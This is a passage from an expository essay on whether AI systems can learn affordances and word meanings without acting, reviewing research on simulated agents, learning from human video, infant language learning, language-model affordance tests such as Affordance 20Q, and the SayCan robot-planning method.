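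In the underlying simulator, many objects of the same kind had the same weight, so an agent could have learned that cups are always lighter than bowls without lifting either. Zhu and colleagues therefore multiplied the weight of each portable object by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5. This alone would have left some answers easy to guess. If a pan normally weighs 1 kg and a mug 0.6 kg, the pan will still be heavier in about 87 per cent of houses. They therefore also removed questions whose answers were too predictable across houses. They say that questions about weight cannot be answered without interaction, which is close to true with both precautions in place.

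The researchers compared agents with people in hand-designed houses. The people explored the houses in virtual reality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Who answered | After exploring freely | After going back |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Language model with only the questions | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Agent rewarded for novelty | 49.9 | 54.5 |
| Agent rewarded for novelty and correct answers | 53.5 | 56.3 |
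| People relying on memory | 63.6 | 87.1 |
| People with a video of their visit | 81.3 | 94.3 |

The novelty reward was for seeing new objects and covering more of the floor, so it encouraged navigation. After exploring freely, the agent with only that reward did barely better than the language model that never entered the house. This result fits the two-box argument but is weak evidence for it. Only about 31 per cent of the questions involved comparing weights, and the agent could have answered many of the others by looking, so it was evidently also poor at looking or remembering. The comparison also didn't include an agent that could walk but not lift, so we can't measure how much lifting contributed.

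The human results are more informative about choosing actions. People relying on memory gained 23.5 points by going back once they knew what to check, while the best agent gained fewer than three. Being able to handle objects is of little use to a learner that doesn't know what to test.

### How much a simulated hand can reveal

The two-box argument also applies to many simulated interactions. If one command raises both boxes and the agent's camera shows the same thing each time, the agent learns no more from lifting them than from walking round them. An action can reveal a hidden property only if something the agent observes afterwards depends on that property, so walking across a plank that may sag can reveal more than picking up an object in ALFRED.

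Simulators limit what an agent can observe. A fixed list of commands rules out any use of an object that the designers didn't include. Most agents get pictures but no sense of touch, so they can't feel that a cup is slippery or a cloth damp. The physics is also much simpler than in a real kitchen. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a simulated household in which bacon counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold, even after it has burned. An agent could cook there every day without learning from that measure how "cooked" differs from "burnt".

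The same researchers built a more realistic flat in which time keeps passing while GPT-6-Astra thinks, and gave the model no demonstrations. It failed at tasks most adults do without thinking. Faced with an unfamiliar tap, it kept pushing the handle instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. It held a fridge door open with one arm but couldn't get the other arm round the door to reach the bacon. It correctly decided to turn off the burner when an egg had set, but acted about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. These are only a few episodes, but they involve the knowledge that an agent doesn't need when it has a fixed "open" or "heat" command. In *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of their survey, Francis and colleagues recommend more work on agents that must physically interact with things to learn new concepts.

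A real arm removes only some of these limits. GPT-6-Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects with real robots, but failed all 11 trials of inserting a plug, which requires precise contact. One of its robot hands gave it no direct feedback about load. The finger joints stalled during repeated attempts to grasp, and the model stopped only when they reached 62 °C, a limit it had set for itself. A robot with such a hand could lift both boxes and still be unable to tell which was full, unless it compared how much each one heated its finger joints.

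## Whether watching others act can replace acting

Walking around two identical boxes won't reveal which one is full of books, but a viewer may be able to tell within seconds from a film in which a removal man swings one onto his shoulder and staggers under the other. The two-box argument therefore doesn't rule out learning from films, provided that the people in them handle things.

A learner can find out different things from still images, video of others acting, and its own interventions. Still images show states, such as a cup on a table or broken china on the floor. Video also shows the events between those states, so a learner can see that the cup broke when somebody knocked it off the table. A learner that intervenes can choose what happens next, and it receives signals that a camera misses. *Ego2Real* (2026) points out that purely visual demonstrations don't directly record physical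 contact. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that recordings of people also lack a robot's sense of its own joints, the behaviour of its motors, and commands it could carry out.

### When watching misleads

Suppose a hundred sealed boxes look alike. Fifty are empty, and fifty hold so many books that nobody can lift them. The people who packed the boxes know which are which and lift only the empty ones. A viewer sees fifty attempts, all successful, and concludes that people can lift boxes of this kind. If she then tries one at random, she has an even chance of failing.

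In the film, the probability that a box rises when somebody tries to lift it is

P(rises | lift) = P(rises | lift, empty) × P(empty | lift) + P(rises | lift, full) × P(full | lift) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for an intervention, here a lift that someone attempts whatever the box's weight. The probability is then

P(rises | do(lift)) = P(rises | lift, empty) × P(empty) + P(rises | lift, full) × P(full) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

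The viewer needs the second number, but she can learn only the first from the film. Watching more closely won't help much, as with the film of the waiters, because nobody in this film tries a full box.

If the packers picked boxes to lift at random, about half the attempts on film would fail, and the film would not mislead the viewer. It also might not mislead her if she knew that the packers know what is in each box. If she saw them fetch a trolley for the other fifty boxes, she could guess that those were too heavy to lift.

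Most film of daily life is like watching the packers at work, since people rarely attempt things they expect to fail. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from first-person film, notes that affordances inferred from human demonstrations are only the possibilities people were seen to use. If nobody in the film stands on a table, the table may be too weak, or they may have had no reason to climb on it.

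### Learning from human hands

A robot can still learn a lot from video of people's hands. *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (Bahl, Mendonca and colleagues, 2023) describes software that finds the first frame in which a hand touches an object, marks the points of contact, and follows the hand's path afterwards. It then transfers both the points and the path to an earlier frame with no hand in it. A network learns to predict, from an image of a scene without people, where a hand would take hold and which way it would move. It can suggest several places, since people pick up a cup differently to drink from it than to empty it into a sink.

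Bahl and colleagues left out the shape of the hand because a robot's gripper is too different from it. They tested the method on two kinds of robot and more than ten tasks. In one use, the robot tried the suggested actions, then tried more like the ones that had changed the scene most. The films gave the robot a good starting point, which it improved on by acting.

In *HumanEgo*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained robots without any practice of their own. A person wearing camera glasses spent 30 minutes demonstrating each of four tasks, such as restacking nested cups or watering flowers. Software erased the person's arm from the film, drew a gripper in its place, and treated the thumb and index finger as the gripper's jaws. A network learned from this data how to move the gripper relative to the objects. On real robots it succeeded in 92.5 per cent of trials on average, and in 75 per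 cent when trained on only 15 minutes of film per task.

A different network, trained on 30 minutes of robot movements that a person had steered remotely, succeeded 51.2 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may come from the networks' designs. The number of demonstrations also differed. Each took about 40 seconds by hand and 60 by remote control, so half an hour held roughly 45 demonstrations by hand or 30 by remote control.

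This is a clear case of a robot acquiring a skill without practising it. But the researchers had to work out how a hand corresponds to a gripper, and the demonstrator performed tasks that suited a gripper. A robot watching ordinary film would have neither advantage.

Larger projects usually combine human video with robot data. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), the human video increased in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours while the robot data and the amount of training stayed fixed. Success on four real tasks rose at every step, though the video came with annotations of the hands' movements. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) cites an earlier finding that two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data worked better than three hours of robot data. But it also cites a project in which too large a share of human data made the robot perform worse.

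*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model that first trained on 50,000 hours of human video alone. After further training on robot data, it succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts on one version of a simulated benchmark and 69 per cent on a more varied version. It scored only 14 per cent on another benchmark, RoboDojo, which suggests that watching a lot of video doesn't guarantee success on a new set of tasks.

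### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested how little robot data a model needs after training on a lot of video. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip. The network learned to predict an internal description of the missing parts rather than every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

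Such a network can predict how a scene will continue, but Assran and colleagues note that its predictions don't directly take account of what an agent might do. They therefore froze the network and trained a dynamics model on top of it with under 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The model received the current frame, the arm's position and its next movement, and learned to predict the network's description of the next frame.

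To choose a movement, the system starts with a picture of the goal. It predicts the results of 800 possible movements, narrows its search toward those that bring the scene closest to the goal, and repeats this ten times. After the robot makes the chosen movement, the system observes the scene again and makes a new plan. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds.

The researchers tested it in two laboratories that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over ten trials in each laboratory. Octo is an earlier model that learned to imitate robot movements.

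| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

Octo had trained on over a million recorded robot episodes, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2, so a lack of robot data does not explain its worse results. But the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show how much the internet video contributed. For picking up and placing objects, V-JEPA 2 also had the help of pictures of two intermediate stages, one showing the object already in the gripper. The researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

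Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *V-JEPA 2.1*, where they improved the video network but used the same design of dynamics model and the same source of robot data. The robot then grasped a cup in seven trials out of ten instead of six, and in eight when it planned further ahead. This suggests that better learning from video helps, though one or two extra successes are weak evidence. The remaining failures occurred because the gripper closed too early, or opened slightly on the way and dropped the object.

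People steered the arms by remote control throughout the 62 hours of recordings, which included both failed and successful attempts. So V-JEPA 2 needed data about actions and their effects, but it didn't need to choose any actions until it had finished learning. Its position was much like that of the reader in the four-learner experiment proposed earlier.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to V-JEPA 2 that uses far more robot data. Its dynamics model was trained on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot. The largest version grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent, and picked them up and placed them in 27 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for V-JEPA 2, because the new system received only a picture of the final state.

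In simulated tests, models of different sizes could move the arm to a given position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but none could push an object towards a target until about 10²². Learning how their own arm moves therefore took about a hundredth of the computation needed to learn how it moves other things. This fits the distinction between navigation and interaction, although both kinds of model learned from recordings.

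Besides more robot data, representing a scene as separate objects may also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded in 35.2 per cent of attempts on a set of simulated arm tasks and never placed an object correctly. A model that represented objects separately succeeded in 86.1 per cent of attempts overall and 76.7 per cent on the placing tasks.

Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model that follows written instructions. It picked up and placed objects in 53 per cent of trials but never succeeded when the task was only to lift one. They suspect that the word "lift" was rare in the robot data used to train it. If they are right, even a robot that has often performed an action may not learn a particular word for it unless somebody uses the word at the time.

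### Matching sentences to pictures

V-JEPA 2 learned nothing about words from its million hours of video, because that stage of its training involved no text. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) examined models that connect words with pictures. They adapted an experiment in which people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall" and then see a picture of a nail. People take about 47 milliseconds longer to confirm that the sentence mentioned the object if the picture doesn't match the sentence, for instance because the nail is vertical.

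The researchers' main model, ImageBind, represents sentences, pictures and sounds as vectors in a shared space. They tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a fitting picture or sound than to that of an unfitting one. They found this effect when the sentence implied a shape (an eagle in the sky has its wings spread) or a colour (coffee with milk is brown), but not when it implied an orientation, apparent size or loudness. The model could match the words "the nail was horizontal" to the right picture, but it didn't seem to infer the nail's orientation from the sentence about hammering.

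A text-only model, GPT-2, showed no effect when the researchers compared sentences that implied a feature with sentences that stated it. ImageBind showed an effect for shape, but the difference between the two models was not statistically reliable, so the study gives only weak evidence that pictures made ImageBind better at understanding sentences. ImageBind's scores also didn't fully explain people's reaction times. Jones and colleagues suggest that people's richer contact with the world may be one reason.

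None of these tests was about affordances, though the hammering example comes close, since it requires knowing which way a nail points when someone drives it into a wall. The models were also small, and their visual training came mainly from captioned still pictures. Newer models do well on at least some affordance questions, as GPT-5.4 did in the test by Siva and colleagues. *EgoContact* (2026) introduces a harder test, in which a model must find the exact place to touch an object to do something with it. The test's answers come from film of people's hands, which raises the same difficulty as the packers' film, because a place that nobody touched might have worked too.

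### One child's head camera

A model can learn some words from much less data if the data comes from a child's life. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on recordings from a camera that a boy wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video with transcribed speech covered about 1 per cent of his waking hours. The model learned to give similar vectors to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different vectors to frames and words from different moments.

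In the main test, the model was given one of 22 words, such as "ball" or "car", and chose among four pictures from the boy's recordings. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. A version trained on shuffled pairs of frames and words did barely better than guessing. So a network can learn what some nouns apply to from a small amount of ordinary experience, without acting on anything. But the model processed the film one frame at a time, so the study doesn't show whether it could have learned "pour" or "break", which describe changes.

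The model was passive, but it benefited from the actions of the boy who wore the camera on his head. He turned towards things that interested him, walked up to them, and held them where the camera had a good view. Adults often talked about whatever he was doing. Training the model on footage from a kitchen shelf, with the same speech, would show how much his actions helped. If the model learned far less from that footage, its original success would have depended on the boy's actions.

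Even with the boy's help, the model had trouble with "hand", a word that children learn early. Vong has suggested that this was because the model lacked babies' experience of their own hands. That may be right, but hands also appear in pictures of almost everything else, so a learner that relies on sight would find the word difficult anyway.

### Can anyone learn language from television?

Bisk and colleagues illustrate what touch and use add to word learning by asking which instrument you wear like a guitar but play like a piano. Someone who had watched an accordionist could answer, so the paper's slogan that language can't be learned from a television is too strong for words like "accordion". Research on infants does provide some evidence for it, however.

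In the best-known experiment, by the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003), American nine-month-olds spent 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards they could tell apart two similar Mandarin sounds better than babies who had heard only English. Babies who had watched recordings of the same speakers showed no such benefit. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) takes this sort of result to mean that infants can't learn language from a recorded tutor. But Kuhl's experiment tested only whether babies could distinguish sounds, not whether they learned any word's meaning, and it did not compare babies who handled the toys with babies who watched someone else handle them.

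Another often cited case is Jim, a hearing child of deaf parents. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* discusses him as evidence that mere exposure to language is not enough. Jim watched television but had little contact with hearing adults. At nearly four, his speech was well behind that of other children his age, and it improved quickly once adults began talking with him regularly. Yet Jim had been free to handle cups and spoons all his life, and had lacked only conversation.

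Children can learn some words without being spoken to directly. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied infants in a Tseltal community, where adults seldom address babies. The infants knew common nouns, and also greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing other people. Unlike a television audience, they were in the same place as the speakers and could watch how people responded to one another. *Learning English with Peppa Pig* (2022) summarises studies which found that children learn much better from conversation than from video, but still learn something by watching.

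The infants' difficulties probably don't carry over to machines. A baby may lose interest in a screen that doesn't respond to her, while a network trains on every frame. A network can also watch far more. Kuhl's babies heard about five hours of Mandarin, while V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video. In the Peppa Pig study, a model trained on the cartoon's pictures and soundtrack learned part of what the spoken words meant, even though the characters often talk about things that aren't on the screen.

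A machine's difficulties come more from what film leaves out. A viewer can learn much about "heavy" from the way people strain, and about "hot" from the way they snatch their hands back. "Lukewarm" is harder, because people seldom react visibly to lukewarm water, and it looks just like cold water. The viewer would probably have to learn that word from what people say about it, much as blind speakers learn about seeing.

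## What language models learn about affordances from text

A viewer who learns "lukewarm" from what people say about it learns that word as the reader does. Language models let researchers test how much the reader can learn about affordances from text, and the first such tests predate the models that now pass them.

### Shirts, glasses and towels

In an experiment published in 2000, Glenberg and Robertson gave 24 students short scenarios with three endings each. In one, Erik wades in a lake and then dries his feet with a towel, his shirt or his glasses. A towel is the usual choice, a shirt is unusual but works, and glasses don't work. The students rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 (nonsense) to 7.

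Glenberg and Robertson compared these ratings with scores from Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), one of the two word-statistics theories they were arguing against. LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each of 37,651 passages of text. It then compresses the table so that each word has a list of at most 419 numbers. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if the words are unrelated.

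The table shows averages over 18 scenarios. The key word, such as "dry" in Erik's case, appears in all three endings. The ratings come from students who judged how much sense the endings made before doing anything else.

| Object | LSA similarity to key word | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (towel) | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Unusual but workable (shirt) | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Unworkable (glasses) | 0.06 | 1.31 |

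LSA distinguished the towel from the shirt, but not the shirt from the glasses. Shirts and glasses rarely appear in passages about drying, and LSA has no other information about them. It also represents a sentence as the average of its words, so swapping one object for another changes that average only slightly.

Glenberg and Robertson chose the shirt and the glasses so that LSA would score them alike. Their experiment therefore shows that people use something LSA doesn't measure, but it doesn't show that text lacks it.

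To the objection that the students had learned somewhere that shirts can dry feet, the researchers replied that they had invented uses they had rarely or never come across, and that the low LSA scores confirmed that the words seldom appear in similar contexts. The students were therefore probably not recalling a sentence they had read. But a reader could still work out the answer from separate facts, such as that shirts are made of cloth and that cloth soaks up water.

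### The experiment repeated with neural networks

In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3, on the same 18 scenarios. They mainly compared surprisal, which measures how improbable the object's name is according to each model. GPT-3's surprisal was reliably higher for objects like the glasses than for objects like the shirt. BERT and RoBERTa, which were far smaller and trained on much less text, showed no reliable difference.

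Jones and colleagues also collected new ratings from 123 students, each of whom saw only one ending per scenario. For the workable and unworkable objects, GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 per cent of the variation in the ratings, while whether the object was workable explained 34 per cent. They concluded that people draw on more than the statistics of words.

Surprisal is a poor substitute for a judgement about sense, though, because it depends on how likely a writer is to use one particular word next, and a sensible sentence can contain an unlikely word. Erik could have used his shirt, a jumper, a scarf or his socks, and the probability is divided among them. The students only had to decide whether the sentence made sense. So GPT-3 may have had more information about shirts than surprisal measured.

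Jones and colleagues cautioned that GPT-3's lack of a body may not explain the gap, because GPT-3 may also have lacked other things that people have, such as innate concepts or the ability to deliberate. They mention an earlier study that added people's ratings of perceptual qualities to word statistics and reproduced people's ranking of towel, shirt and glasses. That suggests LSA was missing information about the perceptual qualities of objects, which need not come from handling them.

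Reporting bias is one reason to expect text to leave such information out, since people seldom write down what anyone can see. Jones and colleagues point out that a golf club would be better than a ham sandwich for chiselling ice off a windscreen, but hardly anybody has had reason to say so. Reporting bias can also distort what text does contain, because people are more likely to mention a cup that leaks than one that doesn't. But a language model may be able to infer that the golf club is the better tool from separate texts, some about soft bread and others about scraping ice with something hard.

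### Fresh questions for newer models

Asking a current model about Erik's glasses would no longer show much, because its training data may include the answer, a problem known as contamination. Glenberg and Robertson put their materials on a web page in 2000, so even GPT-3's training data could have included them. Others have been discussing the examples ever since. For instance, one of the original scenarios involves pressing a skirt with a warm thermos, and The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying* mentions that a thermos affords rolling out wrinkles.

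Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 new questions for *Reasoning about Affordances*. In one, someone without oven mittens has to take a hot cake out of the oven using a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat or a beach towel. The lid and the hat could mislead anyone who chooses by association with kitchens. The right answer is the towel, although people associate it with beaches.

The researchers put the questions to 100 people in Britain, who got about 86 per cent right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored roughly 12 points less when it had to name an object straight away, but 85 per cent when prompted to consider each object in turn before choosing. The older GPT-3.5 averaged about 47 points below people. Adding five more objects to each question in a second experiment made the task harder for both people and models, but GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did much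 better than chance.

Yiu and colleagues had earlier used a similar test, in which people and models had to choose something to draw a circle with, without a compass. They could use a round-bottomed teapot, for example, but not a ruler. GPT-4 scored 75.9 per cent, children 85.2 and adults 95.7, and Yiu's group suggested that learning from text might not be enough for this kind of invention. Gjerde and colleagues observe that the gap between children and adults was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children, yet nobody concluded that children are incapable of this kind of invention.

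Gjerde's questions have since been published too, so newer models may have trained on them. The results for the 2024 models are still good evidence that a system can choose sensible substitutes for familiar tools without having used any. They also suggest that people and models may choose substitutes in different ways. About two thirds of the people said they had pictured the objects, while GPT-4o did best when it wrote out the objects' properties.

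Like the question about plates and frisbees, though, these questions test new uses of familiar objects, not objects that nobody has described.

### Do models rate words as people do?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had models rate about 4,442 concepts on the same scales that people had used in two existing collections of ratings. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct connection with the senses or movement. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, such as sight or smell, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular part of the body, such as the hand and arm or the torso.

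The researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement was lower for the senses than for the other features, and GPT-4's was lower still for movement. When the researchers compared how the ratings as a whole organised the words, both OpenAI models did worse on the motor scales than on the sensory ones. The two Google models, Gemini and PaLM, did about equally badly on both.

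On the scales for touch and for the hand and arm, the two most relevant to handling a cup, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individual people's more closely than those people's ratings agreed with one another. Its ratings for the torso were less like people's. However, agreement between individuals is a lenient benchmark. One person's ratings contain quirks and slips, so a model whose ratings resemble the average of many people's can agree with that person better than another individual does.

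Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak motor results. People may write less about movement, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. They also found that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 mainly on scales related to vision, as one would expect if training on pictures had helped. But the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pictures.

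Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap with further training. They trained one version of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on English ratings from people. The match between the model's and people's rankings of how similar words are to each other rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

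Another version learned only from Dutch ratings of the senses, with no ratings of movement, but its match with people's ratings of movement in English still rose from 0.11 to 0.35. It can't have learned directly from the Dutch ratings which things people kick or chew. The most likely explanation is that the original model already had some of this information and the training helped it use the scale as people do.

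The original model's ratings for vision also suggest a problem with the scale. Their correlation with people's ratings was −0.08, so the model was slightly more likely to give a high rating where people gave a low one. It is unlikely that a model able to describe a cup lacked the information that people can see cups, so it was probably using the scale in some other way.

### What comes to mind first

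In a rating task, the question specifies which feature the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models mention when the question doesn't specify a feature. They gave 21 models words and asked for four or five properties or associations for each. For "sympathy", somebody might say "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". They sorted the answers into categories, such as sensation and movement, emotion, social life and mere verbal association. For each word, they compared the frequency of each category in the models' answers with its frequency in two earlier studies of people.

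The main results concern abstract words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.38 in the first comparison and 0.37 in the second. The researchers estimate that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97 and 0.92, respectively. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and other inner states. The models resembled one another more than people, and larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

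This is only indirectly relevant to affordances, since abstract words such as "justice" don't name objects that people can act on. The second comparison also included 119 concrete words, for which models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. The gap is therefore substantial for concrete words too, although Chlapanis and colleagues treat it as specific to abstract words.

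The same models did far better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 named features. The best reached an average correlation of 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. The gap between the tasks remained when both used the same 93 words and matching categories. On average, models reached 78 per cent of the human level when rating and 32 per cent when answering freely. A model can therefore have information about a word that seldom appears in its free answers.

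Even in large models, ratings of "self-motion" matched people's ratings poorly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of only 0.12 with people on this scale, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller Google model, had 0.69. The large model may have interpreted the question differently. A lack of information about movement in text would not by itself explain the gap, because it should have affected the small model at least as much.

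Chlapanis and colleagues also tested models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained to be assistants. These models were moderately closer to people, though they showed the same general pattern. Part of the gap therefore comes from assistant training rather than from anything missing in the text.

### Twenty questions about a hidden object

*Affordance 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out what an object can be used for, which ratings and lists of associations don't require. The test is based on the game Twenty Questions. A model sees eight possible affordances, such as "pierce through", "store liquid" and "float on water", and must identify the one that belongs to a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but not about its use or what kind of thing it is. For example,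 if the model learns that the object is metal and has a thin, pointed part, "pierce through" is a good guess.

A second language model has a description of the object and answers the questions. It agreed with human judges on 93.4 per cent of a sample. The full test has 1,009 games covering 454 objects and 59 affordances. Jiang and colleagues tried it on 15 models, and five student volunteers played about 30 per cent of the games.

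The table shows some of the results. The narrowing program used lists of ten typical objects for each affordance and always asked the question that should reduce uncertainty most. The fixed-list program asked the same 20 common questions in every game.

| Player | Games won (per cent) | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 |
| Narrowing program | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 45.9 | 18.5 |
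| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Fixed-list program | 24.8 | 20 |

Random guessing would win 12.5 per cent of games. The best model did much better but was still about 18 points behind people. Models did fairly well at affordances that depend mostly on one property. They found "conduct heat" in 55 per cent of games on average, since metal objects usually conduct heat. They found "sink in water" in under 4 per cent, because sinking depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it soaks up water.

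To win, a player must know which properties make an affordance possible, but must also be skilled at choosing questions and stop at the right time. If every answer ruled out half the remaining candidates, three questions would be enough to identify one of eight affordances, but questions about shape and material rarely divide them so evenly. The narrowing program beat every model using only its lists of objects. From about the sixth question on, the models' questions did little to separate the remaining candidates. Around the tenth question, some people also couldn't think of anything useful to ask and guessed from the two or three affordances they had left.

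Jiang and colleagues also converted 295 of the games into multiple-choice questions that gave the object's name. Models answered between 54.6 and 75.6 per cent correctly, a far higher rate than when the name was hidden. The researchers regard this as a shortcut, because a model told that the object is a knife can recall that knives pierce things. That is a good reason to hide the name, but models must then also ask questions, so we can't tell from the drop in scores how much trouble they had inferring affordances from properties.

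But poor questions don't explain every loss. In one game the hidden object was a knife, and MiniMax-M2.5 learned enough to choose "pierce through" but chose something else. A fairer test of the ability to infer an affordance from an object's properties would give people and models the same list of properties.

The players didn't compete on equal terms either. Each model could produce at most 512 tokens per turn, which left little room for the step-by-step reasoning that helped GPT-4o in Gjerde's experiment. GPT-5-mini lost 36 per cent of its games because it repeatedly broke the rules about what it could ask. Without those games, its success rate would have been 35.8 per cent instead of 22.8. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the tested models with much stronger ones. The scores are a useful record of how those models played under these rules, but they don't measure what current models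 know about affordances.

### Is the information missing, or used differently?

These results may mean that text doesn't contain enough information about affordances, or that it does but models use the information differently from people. A model's failure is therefore less conclusive than a success, both about what text contains and about whether learning requires action. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) compared GPT models' similarity judgements with people's. They treated the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a model may miss some of it.

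For familiar objects, the second reading fits better, because in each of three cases the first test understated what the model could do. GPT-4o gained about 12 points when it considered each object before answering, which added nothing to what it had learned in training. Wu's model became more like people on movement after training on the senses, and the models in Chlapanis's study did much better when told which feature to consider.

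Text may even contain information about the scale of the human body, which was central to Gibson's idea of an affordance. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* presents evidence from behaviour, brain activity and language models that knowledge of objects divides between things small enough to handle and larger ones. The journal *eLife* calls the evidence valuable but incomplete.

However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned from pictures as well as text, which weakens the second reading because their successes don't show what text alone can provide. GPT-3's sensitivity to the difference between shirts and glasses is better evidence on this point, but the effect was modest. PIGLeT's comparison is also inconclusive, because the text-trained T5 learned from simulator data too. The newer results do show that a system can acquire a good deal of knowledge about affordances without acting on objects.

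A model whose ratings differ from people's isn't necessarily wrong. If people were asked how much they use their torso to experience stairs, most might say "hardly at all", but a physiotherapist might give a high rating because trunk muscles keep a climber upright. Her rating would be unusual, but she knows more about climbing stairs than most people do. Similarly, someone who thinks of "saucer" before "drinking" when they hear "cup" can still know what cups are for.

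Wu's model learned to give ratings more like people's, but nobody tested whether it also got better at choosing an object for taking a cake out of the oven. A version trained instead on questions and answers about the senses improved much less on the ratings. Training on one kind of task can evidently leave performance on another almost unchanged, so agreement with people's ratings is weak evidence that a model knows what to do with an object.

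A mistaken prediction is better evidence of ignorance. If a model predicts that a paper cup will survive a squeeze that would crush it, the model is wrong about the cup, even if its ratings closely match people's. The first reading is most plausible for details such as how hard one can grip a full paper cup before the sides buckle. People can learn this by handling cups without being able to put it into words, so they can't have written much of it down. None of the tests described here covers such details.

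## Whether robot action data improves a model's grasp of language

A robot, unlike a person, can log every command that its software sends to its arm. Training a language model on these logs might teach it something that text leaves out. Most work combining language models with robots has instead aimed to control the robot using what the model has already learned from text.

### SayCan's two scores

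Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". Their system, SayCan, gives every skill two scores. The language model estimates how likely the description is as the next step in carrying out the instruction. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning on earlier attempts, estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's present position. SayCan multiplies the two:

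P(skill helps) ∝ P(description | instruction) × P(success | present state)

The rule assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose somebody tells the robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" The robot can see an apple but no sponge. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
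| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The language model alone would score picking up the sponge highest, but the robot can't do that yet. SayCan sends the robot to find a sponge, adds "find a sponge" to the language model's prompt, and scores all the skills again. It keeps selecting skills this way until "done" scores highest.

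Suppose the sponge is glued to the counter. If the second network has learned from enough failures of this kind, it may lower the chance of picking the sponge up to 0.01, and the robot will do something else. The language model will still give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.50, because the robot's experience hasn't changed the language model's weights. The success estimates affect which action the robot takes, but not the language model's grasp of "sponge" or "pick up."

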